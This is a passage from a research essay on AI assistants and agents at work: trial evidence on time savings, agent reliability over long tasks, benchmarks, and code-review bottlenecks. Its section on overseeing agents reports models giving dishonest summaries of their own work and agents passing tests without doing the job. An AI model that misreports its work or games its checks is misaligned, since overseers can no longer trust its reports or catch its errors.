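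All three models were also old by the time the results appeared in early 2026. A current reasoning model would probably choose the right course of action more than 56.3% of the time, and might ask about a stiff neck before suggesting anything. That should reduce the first loss. It may not reduce the second, which depends on how well people use a good answer. In the more recent smart-lock experiment, people failed to name most of the errors even with their requirements listed beside the reply.

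Medical exam questions and simulated patients, the usual substitutes for testing with people, did not predict these results. In 26 of 30 comparisons, the models scored higher on exam questions about the same topics than their users scored in the study, and the exam scores had little relation to the users' scores. When language models played the patients, the scores were higher than with real participants and only weakly related to theirs. A developer who tested a medical assistant only on exams and simulated patients would have missed the problem.

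### The case against chat, and for it

Designers have long used two ideas from Donald Norman to explain why people struggle with a tool. The gulf of execution is the difficulty of working out how to make the tool do what they want, and the gulf of evaluation is the difficulty of interpreting what it did. Both apply to a door handle as much as to software (*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, 2026). *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam et al., 2023) adds a third for language models, the "gulf of envisioning", which is the difficulty of forming an intention clearly enough to write a prompt that gets the desired reply.

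Users may not know what the model can do, how to tell it what they need, or what a good result would look like. For example, a traveller making an insurance claim for a cancelled flight may not know that the assistant can read a photo of the policy, that the insurer considers when the airline cancelled, or how detailed a successful claim usually is.

The labels on a claim form show which facts matter, and an empty box shows what is missing. A chat window gives no such guidance, because it starts with one empty box that accepts anything. In most software, a person can click "Sort by date" and get a sorted list without thinking about what sorting means. With a language model, as Subramonyam and colleagues put it, "intentions are actions", so a half-formed intention tends to produce a reply that is only partly useful.

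But a form only helps people who have already found the right one. A stranded traveller who doesn't know whether the airline, the insurer or nobody owes them money can describe the situation to a chat assistant and find out whom to ask. People can also work out what they want as they talk. Much of the friction in Claude's conversations ended in clarification or a better result, and Bean and colleagues saw some participants without medical training steer a model away from its mistakes.

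The objection to chat is strongest when the goal is clear and all that remains is to enter known facts in the right places. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* calls for both models that understand people better and interfaces that guide them more. Neither requires giving up chat. An assistant could discuss the cancelled flight freely, then show a short form for the five facts it still needs.

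### How errors add up over a long job

Many jobs consist of a chain of steps, each of which depends on the ones before. If a job has 20 steps, each step has an independent 95% chance of success and nobody corrects anything, the chance that the whole job comes out right is

0.95 to the power of 20 ≈ 36%

For a job of about 20 steps to succeed 90% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.5% of the time. By this calculation, a model that seems nearly perfect on single questions can be too unreliable for long jobs.

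The sum changes a great deal if someone or something catches the failures. Suppose that after each step a test detects a share *c* of the failures, and the model then gets one more try with the same 95% chance. Each step now ends well with probability

0.95 + 0.05 × *c* × 0.95

| Share of failed steps caught | Chance that all 20 steps end well |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| Half | 59% |
| 80% | 79% |
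| All | 95% |

The model is no more skilled in the last row than in the first. Agents can finish programming jobs that would take a chat user many rounds because they write some code, run it, read the error message and try again. According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic describes Claude diagnosing a broken pipeline, repairing it and testing the repair before asking an engineer whether to deploy it. A chat user can get the same repairs, but may have to run the code and paste in each error message. A user who tests only the finished program may find that a mistake in step 3 has spoiled the 17 steps after it.

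An agent can fix a mistake only if something shows that it made one. If it leaves a digit out of a policy number on an online form, the form rejects the number and the agent can correct it. But if it enters a €140 hotel bill as €104, the form accepts the amount and the agent has no reason to try again.

METR's measurements suggest that real failures don't accumulate as steadily as the simple calculation implies. METR rates a task's difficulty by how long a human expert needs to do it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR expects it to succeed half the time, and its 80% horizon is the shorter length at which METR expects it to succeed 80% of the time. *tdko's Shortform* reports that in August 2025 GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. If GPT-5 had run the same risk of a fatal error in every minute of a task, its 80% horizon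 would have been about 44 minutes (137 × ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5). The actual horizon was shorter because length is only part of what makes a task hard, and GPT-5 failed at some quite short tasks.

METR reports that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third, failed on every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying therefore helps with only about a third of these tasks. An agent with this record gets about half of all attempts right but succeeds every time on only a third of the tasks. Someone who delegates the same report every Friday needs it to succeed every time.

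### What agents finish on real work

Verdicts on agents range from "a week's worth of work" to "not good enough", largely because testers mean different things by a finished job. Three other tests contrast with METR's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced a test made up of real freelance projects. OpenAI has estimated how often agents complete research tasks that its staff give them. The research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own work (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

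| Test | What counts as finished | Result |
|---|---|---|
| METR's standard tasks | Software finds that the result meets set criteria | GPT-6 Astra manages tasks of about a working week |
| Remote Labor Index | Human evaluators find the work at least as good as a paid professional's | Claude Fable 5 succeeds on 16.1% of projects |
| OpenAI's research tasks | The agent completes the task without anyone stepping in | 46% of tasks that take a person two to four hours |
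| Epoch AI's own work | The work meets Epoch's standard for an employee | None of the six models met it |

METR's figure is the most impressive, but it comes from the tasks least like office work. Long tasks are also hard to measure. In early 2026, METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). METR has since added longer tasks, but Faisal notes that most of the human completion times in the new set are estimates. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI systems than tasks that take 2 minutes. Growth in the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller achievement than growth from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

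The Remote Labor Index uses a standard far closer to what a customer would call finished. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* lists 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis, which represent over 6,000 hours of professional work, or an average of at least 25 hours per project. In October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects to a professional standard. By mid-2026, Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, about twice the 8.3% of Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* says the newer models also had better software around them, so the models themselves may not account for the whole rise.

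A project that falls just short counts as a failure in this index, even if a freelancer could finish it in an hour. The 16.1% figure therefore understates how useful the agents' work would be to someone able to repair it, but it may overstate how well agents could replace the freelancer altogether. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that even high scores on such tests wouldn't mean AI could do these jobs from start to finish, because the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained.

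OpenAI's tasks came from people who wanted the results. Agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. If every hour carried the same risk of failure, doubling a task's length would cut a 46% success rate to about 21%. The actual 35% is consistent with agents recovering from many of their errors, though researchers may also hand over long tasks only when they look suitable. The mix of tasks changed after March, so researchers choosing more suitable tasks could also explain part of the rise.

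The average also doesn't show how much success varies by kind of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). Two employees could therefore reasonably disagree about whether the agents are dependable or a waste of time, depending on which kind of work they mostly assign.

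Agents look even weaker if people need them to succeed 80% of the time. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at this success rate, estimates based on METR's chart are 33 times the length of the tasks agents can complete inside OpenAI, and 41 times the length at Google. Faisal gives the real lengths as 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. These figures are a good reason not to read METR's chart as a forecast for ordinary work, but an 80% threshold is very sensitive to impossible tasks. If a fifth of the tasks that employees assign can't be done with the files and access provided, even a perfect agent would barely reach 80% at any length. Naam discusses this objection, but it is still a reason to give these figures less weight than the 46%.

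Epoch's trial included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest-ranked models on Epoch's own index of AI capabilities, so old models can't explain the result. Work that falls short of an employee's standard can still be useful as a first draft, but it leaves a person with work to do.

### How much of the gap agents close

None of these testers gave the same model the same job both in a chat window and as an agent, so their results can't give a single figure for the improvement. The improvement depends on which of the person's tasks the agent takes over.

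Agents help most with moving information between programs. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model can fill in online forms, update customer records and organise a calendar. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, it scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Forty minutes is a long time for a form, although the test's tasks are probably longer than most forms and the user can do something else meanwhile. An agent with access to the traveller's email could find and enter the booking reference and everything else that exists in writing.

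An agent wouldn't know about the free room that the airline offered by phone. It wouldn't have helped much in the medical trial either. With real patients, it might have fetched their records, but only the patient can describe the headache, and someone still has to decide whether to call an ambulance.

Models also still struggle with judgement, however people use them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI for its researchers, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Claude Opus 5.5 came close, and METR rated its work "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it. An agent can try a hundred versions of a program until one passes its tests, but it has no comparable test for whether a research idea is worth pursuing.

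For a programmer with good automatic tests, moving from chat to agents therefore probably closes most of the gap between what a model can do and what it finishes, but it may barely narrow that gap for someone who wants advice on a difficult letter.

### Overseeing an agent

A chat assistant's mistake usually does no harm until a person acts on it, but an agent can act on its own mistake by sending an email, overwriting a file or submitting a claim for the wrong amount.

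The person is also less likely to be watching. According to The Rundown AI, agents at OpenAI ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays, or about 46 hours, per researcher per day, and more than two-thirds of researchers averaged daily peaks of at least four agents at once. Nobody can follow that much work, so researchers have to rely on summaries and spot checks. Some of them complained to OpenAI of "AI slop". An agent's summary of its own work isn't always honest, and OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it was worse than its predecessor at reporting what it had done.

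Automatic tests can't replace this oversight entirely, because an agent that keeps trying until a test passes may find a way to pass without doing the job. METR uses software and human reviewers to look for such cheating before it publishes a score. It has also found that agents do substantially worse when their work is judged as a whole instead of by automatic checks.

Even experts can miss an error at first when they receive a lot of work at once. The day after OpenAI released its mathematical results in October, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

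One sensible precaution is for the agent to stop before any step it can't undo, as Claude did when it asked the engineer about the repaired pipeline. An agent handling the insurance claim could fill in the form, list the document behind each figure and leave the traveller to press "Submit". The traveller would then read a page instead of typing for an hour, but would still have to notice that the free room is missing from the form.

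## Do assistants save time in controlled trials?

In most controlled trials, people finish short, well-defined tasks faster with an AI assistant, often by 20% to 40%. The results are much more mixed when the output is hard to check or the person already knows the work very well.

A trial needs random assignment because people who choose to use AI differ from people who don't. ActivTrak's *AI Users Have Workdays Up to 90 Minutes Longer Than Non-Users* compares the two groups using data from the company's workplace-monitoring software. The workdays may be longer because AI creates extra work, but people with too much to do may also be more likely to try it. If researchers toss a coin to decide who gets the assistant, busy people, fast typists and AI enthusiasts end up in both groups in roughly equal numbers. A difference too large to be chance must then come from having the assistant. A randomised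 trial can still use unrealistic tasks, and participants always know whether they have the assistant, which may affect how hard they try.

### Early trials of writing, coding and customer support

*Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Noy and Zhang, 2023) reports the best-known result in favour of chat assistants, from the first months of ChatGPT. Noy and Zhang gave 453 college-educated professionals writing tasks suited to their occupations and let a random half use ChatGPT. ChatGPT cut the average time by 40% and raised the quality of the work by 18%. The gap between stronger and weaker workers also narrowed, according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang on the productivity effects of LLMs* (2023). Two weeks later, people who had used ChatGPT in the experiment were twice as likely as the others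 to report using it in their real jobs.

The weakness of this trial is that the instructions contained everything needed for the task. Suppose someone writing a real report spends one hour drafting and three hours finding figures and agreeing the wording with colleagues. If ChatGPT cuts the drafting time by 40%, it saves 24 minutes, or 10% of the four hours.

An early programming trial has the same weakness. For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) asked programmers to write a simple web server as fast as they could. Those with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the user types, took 56% less time. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) object in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* that the task is unlike most programming work, and that the model's training data probably included many similar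 servers.

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied the real work of 5,179 customer-support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. They compared agents who had the assistant with agents who were still waiting for it. Agents with the assistant resolved about 14% more issues per hour, according to *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which means they spent about 12% less time per issue. This comparison is weaker evidence than random assignment would provide, because managers may have started with the teams they expected to benefit most.

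*Empowering Business Transformation* (2023) reports that the gains went mainly to newer and less skilled agents, while the most skilled gained little. One explanation is that the assistant passed on the best agents' habits to the others. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a later field experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. There, an assistant improved the way agents dealt with customers, but it didn't help them resolve more of the underlying problems, and it disrupted the work of the best agents.

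### A task that made the assistant fail

The same assistant can help with one task and do harm on another. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues describe how they tested this in 2023 with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The consultants worked without AI, with GPT-4 (then OpenAI's leading model), or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

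Business Data Solutions' summary *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026) reports that consultants who used GPT-4 to invent a product and plan its launch completed 12.2% more of the 18 subtasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of 40% higher quality than those without it. On the other assignment, a business case that required combining a spreadsheet with interviews, 84.5% of consultants without AI reached the correct answer, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups with GPT-4.

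The second result doesn't measure how often AI misleads people, because the researchers designed the business case so that GPT-4 would make an error, as MIT Sloan notes. A model from late 2026 might well get the case right. The researchers also chose the product assignment to suit GPT-4, so the 25% saving doesn't measure how much time AI saves consultants in general. The experiment does show that highly qualified people can fail to notice when they have moved from a task the assistant does well to one it does badly.

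### Office work: what the logs recorded

Short experiments can't reproduce the way most office workers switch between dozens of tasks a day, so *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) studied 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Half of them, chosen at random, received Microsoft 365 Copilot, which puts an assistant inside Outlook, Word, Teams and other office programs. The researchers, most of whom worked at Microsoft, had six months of logs showing what people did in these programs, but not what they wrote.

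Workers who received a Copilot licence spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email, out of nearly 12. This average includes the tenth of licence holders who never opened Copilot. Dillon and colleagues estimate that people who used it in at least half of the weeks saved 3.6 hours a week, or 31%.

The 3.6-hour estimate is correct only if the entire saving came from workers who became regular users because of the licences. The two estimates imply that this group was about 36% of workers (1.3 ÷ 3.6). If occasional users also saved time, regular users must have saved less than 3.6 hours.

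The size of the saving also depends on what counts as time spent on email. This study included gaps of up to 15 minutes between emails, so someone who glanced at a message every ten minutes would be recorded as spending all day on email. Copilot users began to handle their email in fewer blocks, which would reduce the recorded time even if each message took as long as before. A companion study, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), counted only the time people spent reading emails, which was 2.8 hours a week without Copilot. Licence holders saved 12 minutes of that. This 7% saving is similar to the 11% in the first study, but much smaller in absolute terms than the first study's 78 minutes a week.

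Little else changed. Workers used Copilot most often in Teams meetings but spent just as long in them, perhaps because one person can't shorten a meeting alone. Regular users finished documents with several contributors about 25% sooner, but documents they wrote alone took as long as before. These completion times therefore don't show the 40% saving found in the ChatGPT writing experiment. They run from a document's creation to its completion, including nights and weekends, so they could hide an hour saved on drafting, but the time people spent in Word didn't fall either.

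Copilot use varied widely between employers. At one firm, licence holders used it in 6.3% of weeks on average, and at another in 75%. Differences between firms explained more of the variation in use than workers' habits before the study did, which suggests that training or management matters, though the logs can't show which.

### Office work: what people reported

British government departments tested the same product in late 2024 and early 2025, but mostly by asking people how much time they had saved. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) covers a trial with 20,000 civil servants. Participants estimated that Copilot saved them an average of 26 minutes a day.

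This trial had no comparison group. People reported the time they saved by choosing a range of minutes, and the evaluators used the midpoint of each range. Only 7,115 people answered the survey, and they were probably the keener ones. Just 2% of them said they hadn't used Copilot at all, whereas the usage data showed that about a fifth of licence holders were inactive in a typical month.

The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) compared 1,716 users with 2,535 non-users and found a lower figure, 19 minutes a day, after adjusting for their jobs, grades and enthusiasm for AI. But the users had volunteered or been nominated by colleagues, so they may have differed from non-users in other ways, and both groups reported their own times.

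For the Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), 300 licence holders kept a diary of every task they used Copilot for and estimated how long each would have taken without it. The evaluators counted the time spent on a task as lost if the person didn't use the result or did the task only because they had Copilot. This correction cut the average saving on data analysis from 2 hours to 0.6 and turned a 1.5-hour saving on image generation into a half-hour loss. The correction is a little harsh, since an extra chart may be worth having, but most surveys leave out failed attempts.

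The evaluators then watched six people with Copilot and five without it do similar tasks:

| Task | Saving reported in diaries | Observed time with Copilot | Observed time without | Accuracy with / without (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 48 min | 12 min 37 s | 41 min 34 s | 4 / 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 12 min | 7 min 30 s | 7 min 43 s | 4.3 / 4 |
| Making slides | None | 10 min 47 s | 18 min 30 s | 1.5 / 5 |
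| Analysing data in Excel | 36 min | 25 min 1 s | 20 min 33 s | 1.5 / 2.7 |

With so few people, one fast or careless participant could change the result in any row. But the table illustrates two problems that the larger surveys can't detect. Diarists reported saving 12 minutes per email, but the observed saving was 13 seconds. Slides took much less time with Copilot only because nobody had yet corrected them.

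The evaluators found no robust evidence that the savings raised productivity, though they collected little data on this. Some people used the saved time for more valuable work, and others went to training sessions or took a walk at lunchtime.

### METR's trials with experienced programmers

The sceptics' favourite study is METR's trial from early 2025, reported by Becker and colleagues. They recruited 16 open-source programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had high standards. One participant, Domenic, worked on jsdom, an attempt to write most of a web browser engine in JavaScript.

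Each programmer listed real jobs they wanted to do, such as fixing a tool that treated every exclamation mark in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" as a separate sentence. They estimated how long each job would take with and without AI. A random draw then decided whether they could use AI for that job. Because they listed the jobs before the draw, nobody could make AI look better by splitting one job into three or picking easier ones afterwards.

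When the programmers could use AI, most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat and an agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The trial therefore tested coding assistants and early agents, not a plain chat window. Programmers could ignore the AI whenever they thought it wouldn't help.

Across 246 tasks, AI increased the average time programmers took by 19%. The unadjusted difference was 34%, but the tasks done with AI happened to be somewhat harder, and the 19% accounts for that. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards still believed it had cut it by 20%. They reported their own times, but did so in the same way with and without AI, which is much more reliable than asking people to guess how much time they saved.

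Screen recordings showed that people using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting and reviewing. They spent 4% of their time waiting for the AI and 9% reviewing and cleaning up its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Nate Rush, one of the researchers, said in *Experienced software developers assumed AI would save them a chunk of time* (Rogelberg, 2026) that even generally useful output needed a lot of cleaning up before it fitted the project.

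The study might have found the opposite, a large gain in productivity, if it had measured lines of code. On jobs where programmers could use AI, they wrote 47% more lines for each hour they had expected the work to take.

However, the result applies to the people AI could help least. They knew the code so well that they worked very fast without help, and much of what they knew wasn't written anywhere the model could access. AI slowed them down more on tasks they knew better. Becker and colleagues say their findings are compatible with large gains on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. The sample was also small, and the true slowdown could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 39%.

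The objection that participants lacked practice is less convincing. Rogelberg writes that the tools were brand new to them, but 93% had used language models before and 44% had used Cursor. Those who had used Cursor were slowed about as much as the others, and participants didn't clearly improve over their first 30 to 50 hours with it.

### Why the follow-up is hard to interpret

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code. It collected more than 800 tasks from 57 programmers, ten of whom had been in the first trial.

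| Group | Programmers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning | 10 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new | 47 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both groups' intervals in the second trial include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, complains about posts that presented the 18% as a finding that AI raises productivity. METR calls the data only very weak evidence for how much the effect has changed.

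The main problem was that programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. More of them declined to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it.

Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI cuts that time by 5% on eight of them and by 80% on the other two. The average saving is 20%. If the programmer keeps those two tasks out of the trial, the researchers measure a saving of 5%.

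Among the remaining tasks, some people were less likely to finish the ones they had to do without AI, and one person finished none of those. If people gave up on the hardest ones, the average time without AI looks too short. Programmers who did other things while an agent ran also had trouble saying how long a task had taken.

METR thinks the true saving is probably larger than its estimates, and programmers' reluctance to work without AI is some evidence for this. But METR bases its view partly on conversations with programmers, and in the first trial programmers were wrong even about whether AI made them faster or slower. Programmers may also refuse to give up AI because it makes work more pleasant.

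*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside analysis, estimates a time saving of 6% for the whole sample. The saving was 12% on tasks where programmers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the others. To see how much the missing tasks could matter, TFD assumed that half the tasks and programmers were missing and that the missing ones resembled those with the largest gains. This raises the estimate to about 20%, but TFD chose the assumptions to favour AI and doesn't offer the result as a best guess.

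METR's data therefore don't show that AI still slows experienced programmers down, nor do they support a confident estimate of how much it speeds them up. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay and a return to fixed tasks that participants can't choose. Fixed tasks would stop participants from withholding the tasks where AI helps most, but would also remove much of what made the first trial realistic.

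### When assistants save time and when they don't

Asking an assistant can take longer than doing a simple task yourself. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) tested 24 simple tasks and found that AI slowed people down on five, including naming the colour produced by mixing black and white, which most people can do faster than they can type the question. AI still reduced mental effort on 17 of the 24 tasks, so an assistant can make work feel easier without making it faster.

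Assistants save more time when a task is slow to do by hand but has a clear result that a person can check against a source. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), 13 medical research coordinators copied details from study plans into spreadsheets. They started with an empty spreadsheet for one plan and corrected an AI-filled one for another. The median time fell 40%, from 150 minutes to 90. The mean fell only 28%, from about 168 minutes to 121, so people who took longer saved a smaller share of their time. Conditions were better than in an ordinary chat because nobody had to write a prompt and the source was always at hand.

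The consultants' business case had an equally clear answer, but checking GPT-4's version meant redoing most of the analysis. The METR programmers had to check code against project standards for documentation, style and tests. Becker and colleagues mention early evidence that an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution for these projects but missed some of these requirements. In the expected-time formula, each of these problems adds to the time per round or lowers the chance of success.

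Skill can reduce the time an assistant saves, because skilled people are already quick, but it can also increase it, because they can judge the output better. The OECD's *Unlocking productivity with generative AI* (2025), a review of experiments, lists expertise and the ability to evaluate outputs among the conditions for a gain.

In trials with a set task, the weaker group usually gains more. Participants in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) received information about a problem and had to identify its root cause and write an answer. An AI assistant helped both more and less educated people finish faster. It also made both groups more likely to find the cause, and the less educated group nearly caught up. The researchers ask whether people used the assistant productively or just handed in what it wrote. People who only copied its answer would gain nothing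 on tasks it got wrong.

*Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (Stewart, Anise and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with 50 professional designers and 50 product managers, who plan products but don't usually design them. Participants attempted three design tasks with or without Figma Make, which builds prototypes from a conversation. Those with the tool took about 20% less time, and the managers gained more than the designers. The researchers work for Figma, which sells the tool. The 20% also covers only people who completed the tasks, which partly undoes the random assignment. The true gain is larger if the tool kept slow workers from giving up, and smaller if it caused some people to give up.

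Surveys of real jobs show the reverse. Lazer and colleagues found that the time US workers say they save rises steeply with education, income and seniority. The 9% of workers who reported saving eight or more hours a week accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. These self-reported figures don't necessarily contradict the trials. Everyone in a trial does the same task, but at work a senior analyst may write reports all day and a cook hardly any. More educated workers may therefore save more time overall because they write many more reports, even if less skilled workers gain more on each one.

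The age of the model matters too, although no trial isolates it. The returning METR programmers went from slower to faster in about half a year, but the tools, the pay and the choice of tasks changed along with the models. All of these trials predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and the trials closest to plain chat, which studied professional writers and consultants, used models from 2023. A current model would avoid many of their errors, but it might not help as much with a report whose author still has to find the figures and get colleagues to agree on the wording.

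## Why do faster tasks not always produce more output?

Suppose writing takes up 30% of an analyst's working time, and a chat assistant makes it twice as fast. The time the analyst needs for the same work falls by

0.3 × (1 − 1/2) = 15%

or six hours in a 40-hour week. Even an assistant that wrote everything instantly couldn't save more than 30%, because research, meetings and decisions would take as long as before.

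The employer gains from those six hours only if the analyst uses them for something worthwhile. If the analyst writes more reports, a manager has to find time to read them, and the reports are useful only if somebody acts on them.

### Where the saved time goes

Few workers say they spend the time they save resting. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) reports a late 2024 survey of about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that chatbots were expected to affect most, including teaching, accounting and journalism. Among chatbot users, 85% said they used the time they saved for other job tasks. About 30% said they spent more time on the task they had sped up, and fewer than 10% said they took extra breaks.

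Some of those other tasks exist only because of AI. Where employers encouraged chatbot use, about 17% of users had taken on new tasks, compared with about 8% where they did not. Checking AI output and complying with rules on AI made up 35% of the new AI-related tasks, and fitting the tools into the workplace made up another 26%. One in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot also reported new work, mostly from monitoring and responding to their students' use of AI. If one teacher saves an hour on lesson plans and another spends an hour looking for AI-written homework, the school saves no time overall.

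Humlum and Vestergaard then linked the survey to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024. They compared how pay and hours had changed since ChatGPT's launch for chatbot users and similar non-users. The average differences were close to zero, and the study ruled out effects larger than 2%. Even people who used chatbots daily or reported large productivity gains earned no more than they otherwise would have. An earlier version, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), had ruled out effects above 1% and put the average time saving at 3%.

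Time savings can be real even if pay doesn't change. If employers passed on a third of a 3% gain, pay would rise by 1%, which is too small a change for the newer estimates to rule out. Recorded hours won't fall either if people fill the saved time with other tasks. The Danish data are strong evidence against a large early effect on pay, but they end before agents became common and don't measure output.

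### When review can't keep up

Evidence about output is better for programmers because their software records every step. They submit proposed code changes as pull requests, which colleagues normally review before merging them into the product. Most of the tools in these studies are coding assistants and agents, but the same problem applies to the analyst's reports if the manager has no more time to read them than before.

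*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the number had risen 2.3-fold. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise. Developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines.

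AI probably didn't cause the whole increase. He and colleagues estimate that it raised output by 46% at the usage levels of April 2026, based on comparing developers' output before and after they adopted AI with that of coworkers in the same months. Two stricter methods gave average gains of about 14% and 18%. Neither was statistically significant at the 5% level, though both methods may understate a gain that grows with use. The company was also an unusually favourable case because it didn't limit AI spending and had many new projects. Adopting AI raised output by 12% in code from before 2022, a statistically uncertain gain, and by 44% in newer code. That fits METR's finding that AI slowed experienced programmers on large, mature projects.

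The extra code also had to go through review. The number of pull requests tripled, but the number of human reviewers grew only by half. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold, from 11% of the old volume to 32% of a volume 3.1 times as large. The share that human reviewers commented on also fell, from 39% to 21%.

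The company accepted more risk rather than have a person carefully review every change, which would have used up much of the time it had saved. The steady share of undone changes is reassuring, but it counts only errors that someone noticed and fixed by undoing the change. It doesn't measure whether the code has become harder to maintain.

Code review has become less thorough elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations with prominent AI projects. By June 2026, human reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had on all changes in early 2024, and 46% as many on changes without detectable AI use. Reviewers with too much AI-written code to read may therefore be paying less attention to other code as well.

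### When a slower step sets the pace

He and colleagues measured merged changes, which are still some way from a finished product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work further toward that point, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer and agents that work alone.

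| What the researchers counted | Amount with AI, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (published versions) | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to work that people still do, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. They estimate how easily extra code can replace this human effort, on a scale where 0 means not at all. Their estimate is 0.25, so code is a poor substitute. If we assume that code and human effort matter equally at one stage, and set both to 1 at the start, the output of that stage is

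(½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

If human effort stays the same, doubling the amount of code raises output by 21%, and multiplying it by ten raises output by 26%. Adding more code beyond that has little effect. Doubling both code and human effort doubles output. Once code is plentiful, a company therefore gains more from an extra hour of review than from an even faster coding tool.

The 30% may understate the benefit, because a release can contain more improvements than it used to. The data also leave out most software that companies write for their own use. But Demirer and colleagues found little sign that the public was getting more out of the extra software. More new apps are appearing in three of the four app marketplaces they studied, yet total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any of the four marketplaces. More of the new apps fail to find even a modest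 audience. These apps may be poor, or users may need more time to discover the good ones.

### Text that costs colleagues time

An assistant can save the writer of a document time but make the document slower to read. If it saves the analyst 30 minutes on a report, but three colleagues each spend an extra 15 minutes reading the padding it added, the company loses 15 minutes overall. The analyst would still truthfully report a time saving in a survey.

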